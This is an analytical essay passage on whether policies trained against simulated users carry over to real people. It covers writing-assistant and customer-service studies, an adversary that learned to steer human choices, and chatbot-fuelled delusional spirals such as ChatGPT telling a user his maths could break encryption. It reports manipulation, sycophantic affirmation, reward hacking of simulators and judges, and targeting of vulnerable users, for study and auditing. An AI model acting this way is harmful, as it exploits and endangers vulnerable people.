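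Dann and colleagues give an example of the opposite kind, in which a simulator leaves out the static on a television in the background of a scene. The omission doesn't matter for training a policy, because the simulator can still predict every policy's reward perfectly, but a discriminator would reject it at once. Some surface details are useful for Ash, though, because the way people phrase their annoyance helps reveal a mistake.

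The value gap depends on which reward the researcher measures. A simulator could correctly predict minutes of use under every policy and still be wrong about how distressed users become. In training, the policy will exploit only the gap in its own reward. An auditor testing a manipulation finding should also calculate the gap for the harm, because the conclusion depends on both.

Neither method protects rare users well. Each Ash discriminator used 1,600 sessions, half of them real, so a kind of user who makes up one in a thousand has a 45% chance of not appearing among the real ones. As with RIGID, the discriminator can then mistake such users for fake, and here the next round of training would make the user model produce them even less often. In the game, rare users have little effect on a policy's average reward, so an error in modeling them barely widens the gap unless the error is enormous.

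### Measuring the gap with people

Measuring a value gap requires the real reward as well as the simulated one. Getting the real reward takes some computing time when the task is balancing a pole on a cart, but for a policy suspected of manipulation, it requires running that policy on people.

The main obstacle to running this search with real people is what they would go through. The search is designed to find situations where people react in ways the simulator didn't predict, and on a mental-health service that could include someone in crisis. The amount of data is a smaller obstacle, since a million steps is about 40,000 conversations of 25 messages, a quarter of what the Ash simulator learned from.

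Without fresh human data, the method also can't correct the critic's false alarms. Dann and colleagues point out that these otherwise do little harm, because the policy collects real samples exactly where they occur and the next round corrects the critic.

They say in their limitations section that the method assumes active sampling in the real environment, and suggest that reweighting existing data might help where this is impossible, though they haven't tried it. Reweighting works only for situations that are in the data, so if the logs stop at 5 notifications a day, it can't show how people react to 20. But a company can measure the gap for every policy it has already released, as Zhu and colleagues did with their 14 chatbots.

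Dann and colleagues also apply their game to reward models, the simulated raters that chatbots train on. The policy player is then a chatbot trained to score as highly as possible, and people correct the answers it has learned to give. This is much easier to do safely, because people judge the answers and needn't act on them. Simulated users whose beliefs or habits change over weeks are harder to check this way. A panel could judge whether a simulated change seems believable, but not whether real people would change that way.

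A researcher might adapt the rule that keeps the adversary near competent behaviour, so that the adversary seeks errors only among policies whose predicted harm stays below some limit. This would allow mild policies, such as arguing about school uniforms, which could safely be tried on real people. But a simulator would have to predict the harm, and if it is the simulator under test, its predictions are least reliable for the most harmful policies, which the limit is meant to exclude.

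## What happened when policies trained on simulated people met real ones

It is easy to estimate how a policy will do with people by testing it on simulated ones, but checking the estimate takes real people. Two teams trained policies on simulated people, then tested them on real ones, and got different results. One team trained writing assistants, and an assistant trained with the most common kind of simulated user was no more popular with real people than an untrained one. The other team trained a program to steer people's choices, and most of its effect carried over to real people.

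### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, took a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained four copies of it by reinforcement learning. The copies had the same judges and the same training method, and differed only in the simulated user they practised with. All four simulated users ran on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family:

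1. The plain role-player had instructions to act as a human user with a given goal and to avoid giving too much detail.
2. The second role-player had the same instructions, but its opening message came from a real person.
3. The third role-player also started with a real message and had a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
4. The fine-tuned simulator also started with a real message, and had trained on what users wrote in 268,636 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's chatbots.

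Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see, such as converting a website to a PDF. After at most five exchanges, two other language models that knew the goal scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the assistant's reward. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants. Participants saw both assistants' replies to each message side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from that reply, for at least five turns. The study compared the untrained assistant and two trained ones in pairs, with at least 90 people for each pairing.

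| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

The interval in the first row is still consistent with a small benefit. Participants often described replies from the assistant trained with the role-player as thorough but stiff, and replies from the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and natural.

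In the side-by-side design, both assistants answer within one shared conversation, so if one asks a useful question in the first turn, the other can use the answer in the second. The design is therefore better for comparing single replies than whole conversations, even though the training rewarded whole conversations.

People never tried the assistants trained with the other two role-players, so the evidence for those comes from WildBench, a test made of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the last reply in each, and three other language models check it against a list of about 11 points. Against the untrained assistant, the three assistants trained with role-players won 55.4%, 59.9% and 61.3% of comparisons, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4%. More realistic instructions therefore accounted for a little under half of the gap between 55.4% and 68.4%. Running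 the third role-player on a newer model with 32 billion parameters brought no clear gain, but a fine-tuned simulator of that size raised the win rate to 75.0%. The four assistants ranked in the same order when Suh and colleagues started from an even smaller assistant, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to a lucky training run.

WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator's training data both come from WildChat. The conversations don't overlap, but the shared source may still favour that simulator. The simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in maths and coding. The human study covered only writing, so the 58.1% may not hold for other tasks.

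Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write single replies to real conversations from WildChat. On WildBench it tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. WildBench asks for a single reply, the same task this assistant was trained on, so the tie may understate what simulated conversations add. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that a poor simulated user wastes training than that a good one is better than none.

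### Testing an assistant on a simulator it has never met

An assistant trained with one simulated user may learn to exploit that user's quirks. To check for this, Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulated user, including a second fine-tuned simulator that was not used to train any assistant. That simulator was fine-tuned on a larger WildChat release, mostly conversations with newer OpenAI models, minus the roughly 759,000 conversations that also appear in the first release. The table gives the judges' scores, rescaled to 0–100.

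| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the plain role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with varied manners | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

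In the first row, the two trained assistants are almost equal. A developer who tested only with the plain role-player would have seen a 20-point gain for the assistant trained with it and no reason to prefer the other. With the fine-tuned simulators, that assistant gains only 12 points, while the other gains over 20 with every simulated user.

People also preferred the assistant that did best across simulators. Suh and colleagues therefore propose testing across simulators as a practical substitute for a human study, which they call expensive. They paid their 283 participants about $2,800 in total, so the saving is modest for a writing assistant, but it could be large for a policy that people would have to use for months.

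Testing with an unfamiliar simulator as a substitute for real people ranked the two trained assistants correctly but got the size of the gain wrong. The assistant trained with the plain role-player kept 12 of its 20 points on the unfamiliar simulator, yet people could barely tell it from the untrained one. It would have passed a test that only required it to beat the untrained version on that simulator. The evidence for the substitute also comes from only two trained assistants.

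Part of the surviving gain may come from the judges. The test scores appear to come from the same two models that supplied the training reward. If the assistant learned habits that these judges score highly, such as writing longer replies with more headings, it would keep that advantage when the simulated user changed. Suh and colleagues recognize this risk and used different judges for WildBench, where the same assistant won only 55.4% of comparisons. WildBench differs in other ways too, so the drop can't be attributed to the judges alone. A stricter test would replace both the judges and the simulated user.

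Suh and colleagues expect even the fine-tuned simulator to become unreliable as training goes on, because the changing assistant leads conversations into situations that WildChat doesn't cover. They suggest starting simulated conversations from the middle of real ones and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But the assistant then can't learn strategies that help only later, such as asking a question now to write a better draft three turns on.

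### Customers who don't volunteer information

Some of the difference between simulated and real users exists before anyone trains a policy against a simulator. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent was always GPT-5.2 and was not trained on its conversations with customers, yet its success rate was up to 14 points higher with simulated customers than with real ones. In a task to return an air purifier, GPT-4o as the customer gave its full name and postcode in a complete sentence and finished in three turns, while a person sent fragments and needed eight.

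Simulated customers also fill in satisfaction surveys, and training could use their answers as a reward. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and answered far more often that it would use the agent again, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the shop's or airline's final database with the expected one, was no better a substitute for people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes, so an agent could improve on the benchmark without its customers noticing.

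More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after mistakes. Politeness fell from 44% to 28% of turns, closer to the 11% for real people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall resemblance score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

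The fine-tuned simulators in this study did poorly, which seems to contradict Suh and colleagues, but human data seem to help a simulator mainly in the kind of conversation they come from. One of the fine-tuned simulators, UserLM-8B, scored 62.0 for resemblance, compared with 76.0 for the best role-player. It comes from the project whose WildChat recipe Suh and colleagues followed. WildChat users ask a chatbot their own questions, whereas a simulated airline customer has to follow a script of flights, dates and conditions. Suh and colleagues say their own simulator would struggle with this kind of benchmark for the same reason.

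The two studies also measure different things, since a simulator that resembles people more closely doesn't always produce a better assistant. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of resemblance with the quality of the assistants trained on the simulators. Matching people's message lengths and ending conversations when people would were generally associated with better assistants, but matching their capitalisation was not.

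Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations for poor role-play and carelessly completed surveys, and kept only those that passed. One of the researchers labelled 51 conversations by hand and judged 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of those 40. The screening probably removed some genuine but odd customers from the human baseline, which would make people look more uniform than they are.

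### An adversary that steers real choices

A policy that learns to influence simulated people can also work on real ones. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a neural network to the choices of people doing a simple task, trained a second program to manipulate the network, and then tested that program on new people.

The network is recurrent, so it carries a short list of numbers from one round to the next that summarizes what has happened so far, and it uses this list to predict the probability of each possible next choice. Dezfouli and colleagues report in their supplement that the list had ten numbers in the first task, eight in the second and three in the third. They kept the networks small to make the predictions less likely to go wrong in unfamiliar situations. The adversary trained by reinforcement learning against the frozen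 network.

In the first task, a person chooses between a left and a right square and sees a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each round, the adversary secretly decides which squares will pay. It tries to make the person choose one side, the target, as often as possible. But over the 100 rounds it must place exactly 25 rewards on each side, so it can't make the target pay more often.

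The adversary learned to reward the target several times early on, so that the person kept choosing it. It then placed the other side's rewards in rounds when the network predicted that the person wouldn't choose that side. If the network put the chance of choosing the target at 90% in each of those rounds, the person would see only 2 or 3 of the other side's 25 rewards, compared with 12 or 13 if they chose at random. With simulated players who tended to switch sides after a disappointment, the adversary waited until they had tried the other side without success, then placed a reward there just as they switched back.

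The second task tests self-control. A person sees 350 signals and presses the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind. The adversary decides only the order of the signals. It gets no information about how the person is doing, unlike the adversary in the first task, which reads the network's running summary of the person's choices.

The third is a ten-round trust game. In each round, the person receives 20 units and chooses how many to invest. The investment triples and goes to the adversary, which returns some of it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

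| Task | People whose data trained the network | New people tested | Limit on the adversary | Result with the new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 484 | 157 | Exactly 25 rewards on each side | Chose the target 70% of the time |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | 90% of signals of the common kind | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 (selfish adversary), 155 (fair adversary) | Returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | Selfish adversary earned more, and fair adversary left a smaller gap, than with random repayments |

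All of these differences are statistically significant. The selfish trust-game adversary learned a manipulative strategy on simulated people that worked on real ones. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

The network predicted a larger effect than people showed. In the first task, the adversary got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time. The increase over the 50% expected from equal choice was about three quarters as large in people. In the trust game, the adversaries also did slightly worse with people than with the network, although Dezfouli and colleagues show the amounts only in a chart. For the second task, they report how many errors people made but not how many the network predicted.

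They suggest that the shortfall might come from differences between the people who supplied the data and those who took the test. The way the team selected adversaries may also have contributed. For the first task, they trained adversaries with 18 combinations of settings, scored each at nine points in training, and kept whichever of the 162 candidates steered the network best. Choosing by simulated score favours adversaries that benefit from the network's errors, as in the earlier example of an app choosing among many messages.

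The second result also leaves out some people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network only on participants with fewer than 32 errors, and they applied the same cut-off to the people who faced the adversary. This is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying. But if the adversary pushed some people past the cut-off, they were removed too, and the 11.7 would understate its effect. The stakes were also low in all three tasks, with a base payment of 40 cents.

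### Why one policy carried over and the other did not

The networks in the 2020 study learned from people doing the same task as the people in the test, while the plain role-player had only instructions and no human data. The evidence is strongest for this difference, because Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user and got a different result with people. Neither team varied the other differences between the two studies.

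The adversary's options were very limited. In the left-or-right task it had four possible moves per round, since each of the two squares either would or wouldn't give a reward. People in the data had already seen a smiley or a sad face thousands of times, and only the order was new. By contrast, an assistant can write any text and its user can reply with anything, so within a few turns a conversation may have no close match in the data.

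The limits on the adversary probably also helped the results carry over to real people. Dezfouli and colleagues imposed them to keep the problem from being trivial, but in the second task the limit also kept the mix of signals the same as in an ordinary session, so the network mostly had to predict reactions to familiar material. Shi and colleagues' penalty on unusual rankings on Taobao worked in much the same way. Without the limit, the adversary could have filled a session with rare signals, and might have found an order that made the network predict wrongly but had no effect on people.

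The rewards also differed. The first adversary was rewarded whenever the simulated player chose the target, and the experimenters counted the same choice when people played. Two language models judged a transcript to set the assistants' reward, so an assistant could gain reward from errors in the judges as well as in the simulated user. For the training to carry over to people, their preferences had to agree with both.

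Dezfouli and colleagues expect their method to fail when an adversary drives the network into situations that the data don't cover. They propose testing on people, adding the new data, retraining the network and repeating. They conjecture that this will often converge, but they didn't need to try it.

### What a second simulator can show

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran a cross-simulator test, and its result was misleading about real people. They simulated players with Q-learning, here a textbook model of a person who keeps a running estimate of the reward from each side. An adversary trained against those players steered them to the target about 73% of the time. The adversary trained on human data steered the Q-learning players there only 55.2% of the time, hardly better than chance. Requiring it to pass this test would have ruled out an adversary that steered real people 70% of the time.

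| Policy | With its own simulator | With another simulator | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant trained with the plain role-player | 20-point gain | 12-point gain | No clear gain |
| Assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 22-point gain | 20-point gain | Won 58.1% of choices |
| Left-or-right adversary | 76.4% target choices | 55.2% | 70% |

Without human data, a failed test doesn't show which simulator is wrong. Here the Q-learning players were the poor model, since their settings came from an earlier study rather than from the choices of the 484 people.

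Passing the test shows less when the simulators share training data. Suh and colleagues' two fine-tuned simulators learned from different WildChat conversations, but they share a base model and a training recipe. The assistants ranked in the same order with both, although two of those trained with role-players scored 3.5 points lower with the second. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on particular conversations or on which chatbot the users were talking to. The test can't show how people who never contributed to WildChat would respond. As with ensembles, it also can't detect an error that both simulators make. The 283 participants came from elsewhere, so they were a much more independent check.

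Using more simulators reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains user simulators to serve as training environments, tests its agents on nine simulated users. It cautions that even simulators from different model families may share biases, and that nobody has tested whether its results carry over to people.

An invented example shows how much it matters whether two simulators share faults. Suppose 100 policies score well on a first simulator, but only 50 would also work on people, and the other 50 exploit a fault in the simulator. A good second simulator passes 90% of the policies that work, every policy that exploits a fault it shares with the first simulator, and 10% of the other exploits. A poor second simulator, like the Q-learning players, passes only 30% of the policies that work.

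| Second simulator | Share that work, among policies that pass | Share that work, among policies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good, no shared faults | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Good, shares 60% of the faults | 45 of 77 (58%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Poor, no shared faults | 15 of 20 (75%) | 35 of 80 (44%) |

The share was 50% before the test. If the simulators have most of their faults in common, passing the test barely raises the share, although failing still lowers it a good deal. If the second simulator is a poor model of people, failing means little.

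Nobody knows these percentages in advance. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. This costs less than repeating every simulated test with people. The human study could also estimate how often a policy that passes on a second simulator works with people, but only for policies safe enough to try on them.

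## Extreme real users and the risk of rejecting true findings

Tests with real people usually leave out those whose behavior is furthest from the norm. Dezfouli and colleagues dropped participants who made too many errors, Zhou and colleagues had a language model screen out careless ones, and people in the middle of a crisis seldom sign up for short paid tasks. A researcher who uses such data to set limits on realistic behavior may reject responses that some real people do give, including some documented ones that would look absurd in a simulation.

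### Fourteen hours a day for three weeks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), the chatbot later told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world and that his mathematics could break encryption. When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe the chatbot was sentient and contacted authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them about the threat to encryption.

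DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, first published in The New York Times, puts Brooks's conversations at 300 hours over 21 days, or 14.3 hours a day. Fortune (2025) adds that they came to more than a million words. That is physically possible, since it works out to about 56 words a minute, well below normal reading speed. The hours may include pauses, but even if a third of them were pauses, Brooks would have averaged 9.5 hours a day. A simulator with a 12-hour daily limit would have rejected a user with the reported 14.3-hour average.

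The evidence that ChatGPT caused Brooks's delusion is suggestive. He had no history of mental illness, and his certainty broke after he took his claims to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which eventually responded that they weren't possible. That sequence fits the view that ChatGPT kept the belief going, but this is one man with no comparison case, and nobody can say what he would have come to believe without ChatGPT. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports on the lawsuit in which Brooks alleges that ChatGPT caused his delusion.

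NPR also interviewed a man it calls James, who spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from its maker, OpenAI. He recognised his own situation when he read about Brooks. Both men now help moderate the Human Line, a support group of about 200 members, including relatives and friends of the people affected.

### Nineteen chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from the Human Line, and some had already appeared in the press, so the logs and the news stories are not fully independent evidence. The logs contain 391,562 messages. The heaviest user's log has 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day counting both sides. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, although the median was 14.

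Many simulators can't produce a conversation of that length. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in customer service. The simulated conversations had a median of six user turns, twice the real median, but none had more than eight, and a quarter stopped at exactly eight. About one in twenty real conversations had ten or more. A cap on the number of turns excluded longer simulated conversations without anyone judging them unrealistic.

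All 19 people in the chat logs showed delusional thinking, and one died by suicide. The logs can't be used to estimate how common such thinking is, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of it. The detailed percentages are rough because a language model labelled the messages, and people who checked a sample disagreed with 39% of the labels it had applied. The researchers did check every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal ones and 82 of the 133 violent ones.

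After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. If affectionate replies keep people talking, a chatbot rewarded for long conversations would learn to write them. But people already inclined to talk for hours may also be the ones who draw out such replies. Moore and colleagues say that their work shows only correlations and that the experiences may be rare. The logs show that such users exist and what their conversations contain, but not what caused the delusions.

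### From a small percentage to a number of people

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. The last column multiplies these shares by the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
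| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the total lies between 1.2 million and 3 million. If the rates hold, each additional 100 million users would add 70,000 people to the first row. The shares describe a single week, and different people may show signs in different weeks, so the yearly total could be higher.

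The estimates could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that they may change materially, and that a detector for something this rare can flag more healthy people than ill ones. Suppose 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. Among a million users, it would flag 240 real cases and 500 false ones, or 0.074% of users. That rounds to the published 0.07%, though the true share is less than half that. Conversely, if the true share were 0.14%, a detector that missed half of the real cases and had no false alarms would also report 0.07%. NPR could not independently verify the published figure.

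The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. As OpenAI points out, mental health symptoms exist in every society, and a user base this large will include people who have them. For a simulation, the cause of their vulnerability matters less than its existence, because a policy that learns to please its users will interact with these people either way.

### Heavy use and heavy losses

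Emotional use of chatbots is very uneven across users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. It used automatic classifiers to detect cues such as pet names or expressions of affection. For most cues, most users showed the cue in under 1% of their conversations or never. In the top tenth of users the cues appeared regularly, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations.

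The same team ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people finished. Each had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, or 140 minutes in all. Most stayed near that minimum, but a few went far beyond it. By the end, the heaviest tenth of users socialised less and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. Phang and colleagues assigned the type of voice and the topics at random, but participants chose how long to spend, so heavy use could have caused dependence or resulted from it. The most common setup among the heaviest tenth was an engaging voice with no set topic. Design may therefore affect who becomes a heavy user, but the evidence is only a count across nine groups. Another 1,558 people enrolled without finishing, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

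Surveys show a similar imbalance. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of respondents had ever used an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. Of these, 31.1% had used one only once or twice and 7.6% used one daily, so daily users were about 1.5% of the whole sample.

According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot on more days also held more conversations per day and wrote more messages in each. These differences multiply, so someone with three times as many active days, twice as many conversations a day and twice as many messages in each would send twelve times as many messages. The pattern didn't appear in WildChat, whose users as a group resembled Copilot's heavier ones. The simulator that Suh and colleagues fine-tuned on WildChat may therefore lean towards active users, but it doesn't necessarily cover the most extreme.

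Gambling has better records because online operators log what each customer stakes and loses. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analysed a year of data from 139,152 British accounts and ranked customers by how much they had staked in total.

| Customers, ranked by stakes | Share of operators' net revenue |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% |
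| Top 5% | 66.9% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% |

*Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) found that the top 1% in Norway had 17.9% of the losses. The state-owned operator there caps losses at 20,000 kroner a month, which may explain some of the difference from Britain. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Norwegian data include popular lotteries and that study ranked people by losses.

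Heavy gamblers aren't necessarily harmed by gambling. The review *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a study in which the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending, and 29% of that group were problem gamblers. Forrest and McHale also note that cause is hard to establish, since online products may create problem gamblers or simply attract them.

Limits based on questionnaires may be unreliable. When researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost in the past 30 days, only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. Rossow and colleagues say that surveys probably under-represent the heaviest gamblers, as they do the heaviest drinkers.

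### What a sample of 391 people misses

Pohl and colleagues measured belief change in 391 people, a respectable sample for such a study. Suppose one person in 1,000 responds in some extreme way. Each participant then has a 0.999 chance of not being such a person, and the chance that all 391 are not is

0.999^391 ≈ 0.68

The study would probably include no one of the 1-in-1,000 type. It would have a 76% chance of missing a type that occurs at a rate of 0.07%, which is OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania. A researcher would need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one person of the 1-in-1,000 type, and about 4,300 for the 0.07% type.

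Finding no such person in a sample of 391 is also weak evidence that none exists. The chance of finding none falls below 5% only if the true share is above 0.76%, or about 6 million of 800 million users. This assumes a random sample, and a panel of paid volunteers probably misses people in distress more often than a random sample would.

Drawing a larger random sample is an inefficient way to find rare people. Forrest and McHale had the same problem, because many accounts had placed bets on only one day and few belonged to frequent players. They therefore requested 20,000 accounts from each operator, including 7,000 from people who had gambled on at least 100 days. They then weighted each account according to how likely it was to enter the sample, so that the results represented all 10.23 million accounts.

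A chatbot company could do the same. If one user in 1,000 is of a certain type, and half of those users are among the heaviest 1% of all users, then one in 20 of the heaviest users is of that type. A sample of 391 heavy users would include about 20 of them, enough for a first look at how they respond. Those who are not heavy users would be as hard to find as before.

### Why the tail matters more when a policy can target it

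A policy that treats all users alike has little to gain from exploiting rare ones. By the formula given earlier for the chatbots of Williams and colleagues, if 0.07% of users are exploitable, a harmful reply raises the average rating only when the rating gained with each exploitable user is more than 1,400 times the rating lost with each other user. That is practically impossible on a scale from 1 to 10.

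Harmful replies need a smaller gain to be worthwhile if the chatbot can target exploitable users. Suppose that 80% of exploitable users show some clue in the conversation, and that 0.1% of other users happen to show the same clue. Among a million users, 560 exploitable people and 999 others show it. If the chatbot writes harmful replies only to this group, 36% of the people who get them are exploitable, and the gain needs to be only 1.8 times the loss. If 1% of the others show the clue, the gain has to be about 18 times the loss. The rarity of exploitable users then matters less than how easily the policy can recognise them, as in the 2% condition.

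The average effect would hide extreme reactions in a few users. If a policy moves one user in 1,000 by 0.9 on a belief scale from 0 to 1 and has no effect on anyone else, the average moves by 0.0009. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, a trial would need about 770,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

Some rewards favour the tail even without a clue. Suppose a gambling site trained a policy to increase revenue. In the British data, revenue would rise by 3.7% if the top 1% of customers lost 10% more, but by only 0.5% if the entire bottom half lost twice as much. A simulator that omitted the top 1% as outliers would leave out more than a third of the revenue and most of the reason to worry about the policy.

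### Four ways to treat an extreme response

Researchers commonly remove extreme values. In the survey behind *Socio-Demographic Factors, Gambling Behaviour, and the Level of Gambling Expenditure*, the researchers treated the highest reported spending in the second wave as an outlier. They replaced it with the person's earlier spending multiplied by the average growth among gamblers whose spending had increased. This is a reasonable precaution when people misremember what they spend, because one wrong answer can distort an average.

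Deletion also helps when an engineer trains a policy, because the policy earns no reward from the deleted responses and so won't learn to seek them. This protection ends if the company later trains on feedback from real users, some of whom may supply the reward that the simulator withheld. Deletion doesn't help an auditor, because it removes the evidence.

Keeping extreme responses and labelling them avoids that loss. The label should give the reason for suspicion and any evidence that real people respond in the same way. The researcher can also oversample rare users and correct for it with weights, as Forrest and McHale did. Suppose an auditor tests a policy on 1,000 simulated users, 50 of whom are of a vulnerable type, and it harms 30 of those 50 and nobody else. The raw rate of harm is 3%. If the type makes up 0.07% of real users, the weighted rate is 0.042%, or about 336,000 people among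 800 million. This estimate depends on the accuracy of both the 0.07% figure and the simulated responses. Labels also don't prevent the problem in training, because the policy is rewarded for a labelled response just as it is for any other.

A stricter rule is to accept an extreme response only with independent evidence that such people exist. This blocks most invented users, but evidence about how people respond to a new product often appears only after somebody has been harmed. At the start of 2025, there was little published evidence for a simulated user who talked to a chatbot for 14 hours a day for three weeks and concluded that he had broken encryption, but by the end of the year there was enough to accept him. The rule is easier to defend if it requires evidence for the type of person, such as someone who spends most of the day with a chatbot, but not for the exact response.

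The remaining option is to report the result at several levels of strictness, as RIGID does by drawing a frontier instead of choosing one limit. In a hypothetical example, an auditor trains a policy on 10,000 simulated users and counts how many it harms. The limits are percentiles of real people's daily use, and the auditor retrains the policy for each limit because the policy adapts to it.

| Longest daily use allowed | Simulated users kept | Users harmed |
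|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 9,500 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 9,900 | 10 |
| 99.9th percentile | 9,990 | 30 |
| 24 hours | 10,000 | 40 |

An auditor who used only the first limit would report that the policy is harmless, while one who used only the last would report 40 victims, who could be dismissed as unrealistic. The full table shows that 30 of the 40 are at or below the 99.9th percentile of real people's usage. Only the other ten are then in dispute, and it is worth gathering independent evidence about them.

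This approach needs four training runs instead of one and gives the reader four results. For a manipulation finding, it still seems best, with the most extreme cases labeled and only impossible responses deleted. An engineer who wants a policy that works for most customers can reasonably exclude more responses, provided somebody also tests the finished policy on the excluded users.

### When "someone might respond that way" excuses too much

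Among 800 million people, almost any behaviour will turn up somewhere, so a researcher can defend any simulator loophole by saying that someone might respond that way. That defence is worthless if no evidence could count against it.

Anyone who defends a simulated user's extreme response as realistic needs evidence of real people who respond that strongly to the same treatment. It isn't enough to find people who ended up just as wrong, though the cases in this section are easy to misuse that way. In PersuasionTrace, a simulated listener's belief jumped from 0.03 to 0.92 after someone repeated one sentence four times. Brooks's case doesn't show that this jump is realistic, because he came to his false belief over three weeks of conversation with a chatbot that answered his doubts and kept affirming him.

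Failing to find such people would count against the defence, though never conclusively. If 135 people faced the repeated sentence and none made the jump, the true share could still be as high as 2.2%. If none of 30,000 did, the share would probably be below 0.01%. But 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users is 80,000 people, so whether the response deserves attention also depends on how much harm it would do. A jump in someone's view on internet censorship is less serious than a patient stopping their medication.

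A claim that a policy targets these people needs evidence that the policy can identify them. A company could test this on past conversations by checking whether a classifier that sees only the early messages can pick out the users who later showed signs of distress. If the classifier does no better than chance, targeting is unlikely at that stage, although a chatbot can learn more by asking questions later.

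To establish cause, a company would have to assign users at random. Testing a policy it expects to do harm would be unethical, but companies routinely replace one version of a chatbot with another, and they could give each version to a random half of users for a few weeks. At a base rate of 0.07%, a study would need about 34,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that one version doubles the rate, and about 2.4 million per group to detect a 10% relative increase. A service with hundreds of millions of users could run the larger study, but an academic panel couldn't. False alarms from the detector would dilute any difference between versions, so both studies would need more people.

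OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. It did not report whether fewer users showed signs of psychosis or mania afterwards. If these signs became less common among users randomly assigned the update, that would be good evidence that the chatbot's replies had contributed to them.
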